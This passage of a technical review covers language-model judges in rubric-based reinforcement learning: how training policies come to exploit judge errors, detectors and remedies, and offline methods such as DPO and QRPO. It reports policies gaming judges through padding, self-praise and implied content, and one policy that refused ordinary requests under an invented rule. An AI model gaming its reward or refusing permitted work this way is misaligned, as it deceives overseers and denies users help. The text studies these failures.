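In *QUBRIC*, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon found little difference between three training judges. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from example answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results, and two of the tests come from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses in pairs.

| Training judge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
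|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The three policies differ by at most 1.9 points on any test, compared with 4.3 points across the five judges in *Judging the Judges* on HealthBench, but training also improved their scores less. On the hard prompts, the gain was 3.3 points with the best judge and 1.8 with the worst. That is nearly the same ratio as in *Judging the Judges*, so the contrast between the experiments is partly due to the smaller gains overall. The choice of judge may matter less for a policy that has already had more training, though neither experiment tested its judges on a second policy.

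The choice of evaluation judge does not explain the contrast. When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the policies in *Judging the Judges*, the ranking changed, but the gap between the best and worst single judges under its grades was still more than four points. In *QUBRIC*, Sonnet 4.6 was both a training judge and the evaluator, yet the policy trained with it scored lowest or tied for lowest on every test.

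Rubric quality is a more plausible reason. Zhang and colleagues wrote criteria that state the facts to look for, such as "water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", so the judge needs to know less itself. Four judges agreed with a reference judge more closely on these criteria than on vaguer ones (average Cohen's kappa 0.72 versus 0.61), but only 59 verdicts were on the vaguer ones.

Yet many of the rubrics in *Judging the Judges* were just as explicit. One required a response to name both the hormone motilin and the "migrating motor complex", a pattern of gut contractions. The response named only motilin, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.00 out of 5 while DeepSeek gave it 2.63. Each judge returned one rating for the whole rubric, so it had to decide how many points to deduct for the omission. In *QUBRIC*, the judge graded each criterion separately and fixed weights determined the deduction,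 which probably made the judges' rewards more alike. But separate grading is not enough by itself, because the probes also graded one criterion at a time and produced very different policies.

The judges in *QUBRIC* differed in strictness. On 100 verdicts that people had checked, Qwen3-235B wrongly accepted 16 criteria and wrongly rejected one, while Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 18. The policies trained with them still came out similar, as the theory predicts if each judge was uniformly strict or lenient.

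Chance may account for much of the remaining difference between judges. *QUBRIC* reports no repeated runs for its judge comparison, and *Judging the Judges* reports none for HealthBench. In the repeated runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues, HealthBench scores had standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.4 points. With a standard deviation of 1.4 and one training run with each judge, the best and worst scores would differ by about 2.4 points on average among three equally good judges, and by about 3.3 among five. Chance differences of this size would cover all the differences in *QUBRIC* and most of the 4.3 points in *Judging the Judges*, although the policies and some of the tests differed between the studies. A developer who wants to detect a two-point difference between judges would therefore need several training runs with each.

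## Training experiments on models that learn to exploit the judge

Researchers cannot detect reward hacking from training scores alone, so they also grade the policy's responses another way, usually with stronger judges not used in training.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a reference panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the policies' responses to 300 test prompts every 25 steps.

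They chose these two judges by comparing several candidates with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained policy's responses:

| Judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Accepts what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
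| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These figures are shares of all verdicts, so they are lower than the false positive and false negative rates used in the theory. The untrained model's medical responses satisfied roughly 30% of the criteria by weight, so GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 15% of the unmet criteria (10.3 / 70) and wrongly rejected about 23% of the satisfied ones (6.8 / 30). At these rates, 1 − FP − FN is about 0.6, and the theory for constant error rates would predict steady improvement.

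The two judges' results were closer to each other when Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts. GPT-OSS-120B reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 in both medicine and science, about the same as the panel members, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science.

### The exploitation rate

To measure how much of the policy's progress came from the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at new credits, the criteria that the training judge accepts at one checkpoint but did not accept 25 steps earlier:

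exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the first is the only one the whole panel rejects, the rate is 50%. The measure is conservative because it does not count a criterion as exploited when the panel is split.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the rate for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

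The share of new credits that are wrong can also rise because a policy has fewer real improvements left to make. If 40 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 40 of 60 later, the share rises from 40% to 67% even though the number of wrong credits stays the same. But other measures confirm that the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini stopped improving. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

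HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per condition, but the final difference of 0.039 is larger than chance would usually produce, judging by the repeated HealthBench runs of Zhang, Li and colleagues.

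### Which errors the policies exploited

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each one and sorted the descriptions into three types:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion had several parts, and the response met only some of them.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The judge credited a claim that the response never stated, or a claim without the explanation that the criterion required.
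- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The response covered the right topic or a related concept, but not the specific point.

Response D in the acidosis example would be a case of implied content if the judge inferred the dose from the calculation. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policies wrote more and more responses that came close enough to a criterion for the judge to accept them, and apparently did not find a single trick that worked everywhere. Splitting multi-part criteria into separate ones might prevent many of the partial-satisfaction errors, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

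### When to stop training

Regular grading by three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They compute it in three steps:

1. The current policy receives each test prompt together with its rubric and writes ten responses.
2. The same policy then computes how probable each of these responses is with the rubric in the prompt and without it, as an average log-probability per token.
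3. The gap is the average difference: log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it.

The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric that it would write with it. This is a useful target because even the untrained model does well when it has the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave those responses 0.75, about twice the best score that the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without the rubric.

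Within each run, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with GPT-4o-mini as the judge it did not indicate that training should stop. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with that judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its own peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

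The gap measures only how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

### When the rubric rewards worse responses

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of exactly that problem in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. When the panel members used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy's response to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the responses without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. They also rated each response from 1 to 7:

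| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including content. Criteria that reward the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Satisfying more criteria had almost no relation to the *share* of claims that were false, so the responses seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

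The comparison without rubrics may exaggerate the decline because the judges were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. No physicians compared the responses. Still, all three judges gave the trained policy lower overall ratings, by 0.74 to 1.39 points.

Despite this loss, the policy's score rose on HealthBench, which also uses rubrics. But when the panel compared responses to HealthBench prompts without using rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's responses in 57% of the cases counted. HealthBench gains in other experiments, including those that compare training judges, could therefore hide a similar decline.

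### Judges with planted biases

In ordinary training nobody knows when exploitation began or which flaw started it. Wang and colleagues built a testbed called CHERRL in which both are known. One judge scores each response against the rubric, and a second one checks for a single arbitrary feature:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on health prompts and on prompts with detailed instructions. The bonus was 1 if a response had a particular feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a specific format. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the reward had clearly diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

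| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and in poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor responses. Self-praise had the lowest values and took the longest to spread, probably because responses that contained it got lower rubric scores at first. In the other two of the eight runs, the policy never exploited the bias.

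Self-praise also did the most damage. The health policy trained with this bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training, while training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. The harm did not always show on Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model judge. Among the policies trained on instructions, the one that had learned self-praise scored higher there (10.5) than the one trained without a planted bias (8.5).

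Wang and colleagues then built a detector, a language model agent that reads the training log but does not see the bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut the policy may be using, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it began. The best version found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed three of the six. But the test included only runs with exploitation, so it does not measure how often the detector raises false alarms.

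### Which flaw a policy finds first

Real judges have many flaws at once. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one a policy will exploit first from the number of times per step that it earns a reward:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × false positive rate for the pattern

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 1.2, so the policy should learn the first pattern sooner.

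Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, where a program hidden from the policy could check the answers. The judges had the correct answers but sometimes accepted responses with no real content. Such responses are rare, so the researchers first fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to produce 14 patterns of them at different rates. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that fooled the judge most often came first in only six. Without the fine-tuning, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps.

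All 12 runs used hard problems. When a policy rarely solves a problem, an empty response that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, and GRPO then gives it a very large advantage.

Lyu and colleagues tested two judges, whose accuracies on the policy's ordinary answers were 0.979 and 0.933. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three, because the more accurate judge accepted more empty responses. Fixing a known flaw may not prevent exploitation. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern of exploitation with a rule, and in three of those runs the policy went on to exploit the pattern they had predicted would come next.

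### Judges without reference answers

A judge that has no correct answer to compare with must rely on its own knowledge, and a policy can learn to exploit the gaps in that knowledge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. At that rate, answering earns 0.7 to 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for "I don't know", so the policies learned to answer every question.

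Uniform leniency normally cancels out in GRPO, but it did not here because "I don't know" had a fixed reward that the judge's leniency could not raise. The experiments also used a stricter threshold, at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. This removed the general leniency, but the judge could still be wrong about particular answers.

Judges sometimes work without reference answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) converts a language model into a decision model and uses about a hundred labelled examples to make its stated probabilities more accurate. Training with this judge raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, by 4.65 points. On 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed before training, training with the judge still improved it, but less than training with the answer key did.

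### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. They trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, and then trained three policies against these small judges for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained with a judge that gave only a score ended up exploiting it. The training judge's scores approached the maximum of 9 while the reference judge's scores fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the exploitation. Giving the largest judge rubrics written by the reference judge raised its agreement with the reference judge from 0.88 to 0.90 but did not prevent the exploitation.

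When policies were trained with judges that had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, their scores from the reference judge rose too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But one policy, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule as the reason and add text praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 responses that Liu and colleagues read. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target this behaviour did not stop the judge from being fooled.

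The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, above the much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies did not do as well there. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether judges from other companies would have made the same mistake.

The reasoning judges probably learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its standards. Liu and colleagues trained another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without having it imitate the reference judge's reasoning. It agreed with the reference judge almost as well as the one that did (0.851 compared with 0.859), but the policies trained with it earned high scores only from the training judge. Higher scores from a stronger judge therefore don't prove that the responses are better, particularly if the training judge learned from it. In this case,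 only reading the responses revealed the problem.

### Remedies for the judge's errors

The most direct remedy is a better judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares 12 pairings of judge and policy and finds that policies exploit more accurate judges less deeply (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Accuracy did not clearly predict how soon exploitation began. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge also reduced the loss of overall quality in comparisons without rubrics, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Combining judges can also help, but judges often make the same errors.

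Developers can also check responses before the judge grades them. *MEMENTO* (2026), which describes an agent for long documents, reports frequent reward hacking in early experiments. The training process now screens answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, and gives no reward to those that fail. A different judge is used for evaluation, but both judges are Qwen models and may share weaknesses.

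In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the same judge but ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step. They use the same remaining criteria for all responses in a group, so the scores stay comparable. The judge still grades against the full rubric in one call, so the number of calls doesn't change.

When criteria are ignored at random, a shortcut that satisfies only one criterion raises the score only some of the time. Suppose one response is 4 points ahead of its group's average because of a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being ignored, both responses lead by 2 points on average, but the first lead has a standard deviation of 2 points and the second only 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts, though they present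 this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade responses to prompts from other benchmarks. The table gives Sonnet's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy size | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
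| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline that follows a policy's best point. The largest science policy peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with 50% dropout, both around step 200, and then lost much of its gain either way. A developer who can occasionally grade with a stronger judge would gain more by stopping near the peak than by using dropout, which is more useful to developers who can't tell where the peak is.

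Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score late in training by half a point. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most also lowered the score, from 28.2 with the unchanged rubric to 27.0. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than ordinary dropout at every model size, because a near-copy of a dropped criterion could no longer reward the same shortcut. Each result comes from a single training run.

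### Remedies for the rubric's omissions

Negative criteria can fill gaps in the rubric that a better judge or dropout would leave, by penalizing padding, false claims or self-praise. The paper on AdvancedIF, a benchmark for following instructions, proposed such criteria after the policies it trained began to add flattering assessments of their own work. Mahmoud and colleagues name negative criteria as a next step but have not tested them.

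Their figures suggest that a few light penalties would not be enough. In the medical run with the strong judge, satisfaction of the criteria that reward content rose by 14.9 points. These criteria carry 90.2% of the weight, so the rise added about 13.4 points to the rubric score. Satisfaction of the criteria that penalize faults fell by 2.0 points, which lowered the score by less than 0.2 points. Even a response that failed all the penalizing criteria would lose only 8.6 points.

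HealthBench gives penalty criteria 22.5% of the weight. Grading with its rubrics picked the same response as the panel did without rubrics in 58.5% of cases, compared with 27.8% for the training rubrics. The prompts also differed, so the heavier penalties may not fully explain the gap.

A judge can enforce a negative criterion only if it can recognize violations. A weak judge enforcing a ban on medically incorrect statements, for example, will miss some of them. Criteria written in advance also cover only the faults that someone has thought of, which is one argument for updating rubrics during training.

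## Scoring answers before training begins

If a judge scores a fixed set of responses and is not used during training, training cannot expose new flaws in the judge, because new responses receive no reward. Errors in the stored scores still affect what the policy learns. The developer also needs a method that can train on old responses, which ordinary GRPO cannot do.

### Keeping only the best responses

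The simplest method is to fine-tune the policy on only the high-scoring responses. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in each example, so the scores matter only for choosing the examples. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) treat this method as a form of offline reinforcement learning and note that developers can repeat the cycle of generating, filtering and fine-tuning.

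In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a set of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. They had GPT-5.1 write six responses to each prompt in a random sample and scored the responses against the prompt's rubric. They kept the best response if it scored above 0.6 and otherwise discarded the prompt. Of the four acidosis responses, this filter would keep only A, which scored 0.7.

Fine-tuning on 30,000 such responses raised Qwen3-14B-Base's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 44.4, although live training with rubrics reached 66.2. Most of the gain from fine-tuning probably came from imitating GPT-5.1, and little from the scoring of responses. Li and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt. A policy trained with only one, and therefore without any selection, still scored 43.6. Choosing the best of 12 raised this to 48.8.

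Filtering also discards much of the information in the judge's scores. The policy never learns from the rejected responses, and a response that barely passed the threshold counts as much as an excellent one.

### Turning scores into pairs

The developer can also use the poor responses by pairing a better and a worse response to each prompt, based on their stored scores. DPO then trains the policy to favour the better response in each pair.

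Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, did this for a family of open Swiss language models. They collected responses from 24 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B then rated 6.2 million responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Each aspect required its own call, so the judge made about 25 million calls, but it generated only one token in each. The score for each aspect was the judge's expected rating, as in *Judging the Judges*.

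For each prompt, Xu and colleagues paired the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. They trained their 70-billion-parameter model on the resulting 245,898 pairs. Choosing the extremes makes it unlikely that noise has reversed the order of a pair. It also favours responses that the judge overrates, because the highest of many scores is the most likely to contain an error in the response's favour.

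### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a common objective in reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The derivation has five steps.

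1. The policy that maximizes this objective is the one that Zhang and colleagues analysed in *Chasing the Tail*. For a response y with reward r(y), its probability is π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z. The number Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
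3. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. For a better response b and a worse response w, r(b) − r(w) = β log(π\*(b) / π_ref(b)) − β log(π\*(w) / π_ref(w)).
4. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, turns this difference into the probability that a grader prefers b. The probability is σ(r(b) − r(w)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).
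5. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π\* and minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(b) / π_ref(b)) − β log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) )

The loss no longer contains a reward. The algorithm uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to two stored responses, so training doesn't require a judge or newly generated text.

DPO uses the scores only to decide which response in a pair is b and which is w. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. In the acidosis example, where A scored 0.7, B 0.5 and D 0.3, the pair A and B starts with the same loss as the pair A and D, although the second gap is twice as large. A pair with scores of 0.52 and 0.50 also starts with that loss, even if the difference is only noise.

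Later in training, DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the policy could degenerate. But the weighting also applies to mislabelled pairs. If a policy has learned from other examples that stating the dose matters, a pair wrongly labelled in favour of a response that omits it may get more weight than a correctly labelled pair.

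The method works best when the stored responses come from the reference model. If another model wrote them, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses, then using that model as the reference.

### Fitting the scores themselves

DPO has to push two responses apart even when both are excellent. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, developed a method, QRPO, that trains on one response at a time. It starts from the second step of the DPO derivation, rearranged:

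β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z

If the right-hand side were known, ordinary regression could train the policy to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. The stored score supplies r(y), but Z is a sum over every possible response, which is impossible to compute in practice, and a single response provides no way to cancel it.

Z equals the average of exp(r / β) over responses from the reference model, and it is hard to estimate by sampling when β is 0.1. A response that scores 1 then contributes 148 times as much to the average as one that scores 0.5, so a few rare, excellent responses dominate it, and most samples miss them. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards and the same β, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

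They avoid the problem by replacing each score with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that scores at least as well as 90% of them has a q of 0.9. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses lie evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The average then becomes a simple integral:

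Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t / β) dt = β × (exp(1 / β) − 1)

With a β of 0.1, Z is about 2,203 for every prompt, and β log Z is about 0.77. The loss for one response is therefore

loss = ( q − 0.77 − 0.1 × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) )²

This gives every response a definite target:

| Quantile of the response | Target probability, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 times as high |
| 0.9 | 3.7 times as high |
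| 0.75 | 0.8 times as high |
| 0.5 | 0.07 times as high |

Training makes responses above the 77th percentile more likely and all others less likely, so it can raise the probability of two excellent responses to the same prompt. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the ideal result as close to a policy that writes 1/β + 1 responses (11 here) and keeps the best one.

Estimating the quantiles requires more grading in advance, because the judge also has to score some of the reference model's responses to each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 of these responses per prompt. Using more helped steadily when the reference model had also written the training responses. When a stronger model had written the training responses, one to three reference responses were enough, because most of the stronger model's responses scored higher than nearly anything the reference model produced.

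The table compares QRPO with three other methods that learn from stored responses. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length. REBEL fits the difference between the scores of two responses, so it needs pairs but does use the size of the gap. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, for two models and two training sets, and the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

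| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO scored highest or tied for highest in every column, though often by a small margin. REBEL did no better than DPO in most columns, so using the size of the gap is not an advantage in itself. On LeetCode, fine-tuning on correct solutions alone lowered the score from 20.9 to 18.8. The chat scores came from a reward model, ArmoRM, and the LeetCode scores from test cases, so the experiments do not show how a language model judge's errors would affect QRPO.

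Training on the scores themselves may also preserve corrections that preference pairs lose. ArmoRM's developers had trained it not to favour long answers. The DPO and SimPO policies still clearly favoured them, while the QRPO and REBEL policies did not. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that turning the scores into pairs discarded the correction.

However, quantiles do not preserve the distance between scores. Four reference responses that score 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 have the same quantiles as the four acidosis responses, so QRPO magnifies small, noisy differences much as GRPO does. Ties are also common with rubrics, because a rubric with three criteria allows at most eight different scores. The quantiles are then not spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the formula for Z is not exact. Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate version of QRPO for such cases, which estimates Z directly from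 the quantiles.

*Apertus* (2025), the report on the first generation of the Swiss models, describes using a language model judge with QRPO. The judge, Qwen3-32B, scored responses by how well they followed a charter of eleven articles, then ranked the five best responses to each prompt by comparing them in pairs. The developers then trained the Apertus model on the results.

### Training on written feedback

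A stored judgment can be a written comment instead of a number. In the acidosis example, a comment could record the difference between B and C, which both score 0.5.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train on such comments directly. They place the feedback in front of the prompt and fine-tune the policy to produce the response that received it. The policy learns what kind of response gets "correct but verbose" and what kind gets "incoherent and incomplete". When the model is in use, the developer puts positive feedback in front of each prompt. With perfect training, the policy would follow

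π(response, given prompt and feedback) ∝ π_ref(response, given prompt) × P(feedback, given prompt and response)

This resembles the first step of the DPO derivation, with the probability of the feedback in place of exp(r / β). Poor responses become useful examples because the policy learns to associate them with criticism.

Luo and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using feedback from GPT-5-nano. It raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, while fine-tuning on just the correct responses reached 30.4%. A later stage with fresh feedback during training raised accuracy to 38.7%.

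The policy had learned to match its responses to the feedback. On MATH500, it solved 68.5% of the problems after a positive comment and 17.1% after a negative one. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the responses contained code, compared with 22.7% after the positive comment.

The method does not need numerical scores, but this experiment still relied on known answers, because Luo and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect response per problem before asking for feedback. On open-ended tasks, a developer would have to choose the responses some other way, and the feedback would probably be less reliable.

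### Training a cheaper scorer

Stored judgments can also train a reward model that scores new responses live, as in Constitutional AI and DeepSeek-R1. When the judgments are pairs, the usual loss is −log σ(r(b) − r(w)), where r(b) and r(w) are the reward model's scores for the better and worse responses. This loss has the same form as the DPO loss, but it trains a separate scorer and leaves the policy unchanged.

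Xie and colleagues trained probes, which take little compute to run, on GPT-4o's verdicts. The probes judge one criterion at a time rather than imitating whole ratings, so they can be applied to new rubrics. A probe trained on science questions agreed well with the reference verdicts on medical questions, though Xie and colleagues warn that this does not make it reliable in every field.

The labels can also be cheap. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes relabelling 20,000 pairs from two public datasets, which already had GPT-4 labels, with 80 automatically written programs at about a fiftieth of the cost of calling GPT-4. The researchers then trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on each set of labels. On RewardBench, which tests how often a scorer picks the better of two responses, the models trained on the programs' labels scored 3.6 and 4.05 points higher than those trained on GPT-4's.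 RewardBench measures accuracy on fixed responses, which previous experiments found to be a poor guide to a scorer's value in training.

A reward model also brings back the risk that the policy learns to exploit the scorer, and the reward model may be easier to fool than the original judge.

### A full example: checklist feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes the whole process of training on stored scores, including its costs. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), grades answers against a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each weighted from 0 to 100. The researchers used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

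1. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist for each. It first saw responses of varying quality from four smaller models, and then listed the ways in which a response could fail.
2. The policy wrote two responses to each instruction.
3. The 72-billion-parameter model judged each response on each criterion with a score from 0 to 100. It gave 25 such scores, and the researchers used the average.
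4. Where a program could check a criterion exactly, such as a required keyword, the program's result (0 or 100) was averaged with the judge's score.
5. The researchers combined the scores by weight and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion.
6. They trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, going through the data twice.

Every checklist also included the same added criterion, which required a direct answer without off-topic material, in a suitable tone. In early experiments, some policies had learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response. Training on stored scores therefore does not prevent reward hacking if the scores already favour the wrong responses.

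The filter in the fifth step selects pairs by their largest gap on any single criterion, but the combined score decides which response wins, so a pair can pass the filter even when its combined scores are close. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and one response scores 90 and 20 while the other scores 10 and 95. The 80-point gap on the first criterion may be large enough to keep the pair, but the combined scores are 55 and 52.5. DPO then fully favours the first response, even though it leads by only 2.5 points.

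For comparison, the researchers labelled the policy's responses with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist, which also gave 25 scores per response. The first three tests in the table measure how well a model follows instructions, and the last two measure general helpfulness.

| Source of the labels | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-adjusted) |
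|---|---|---|---|---|---|
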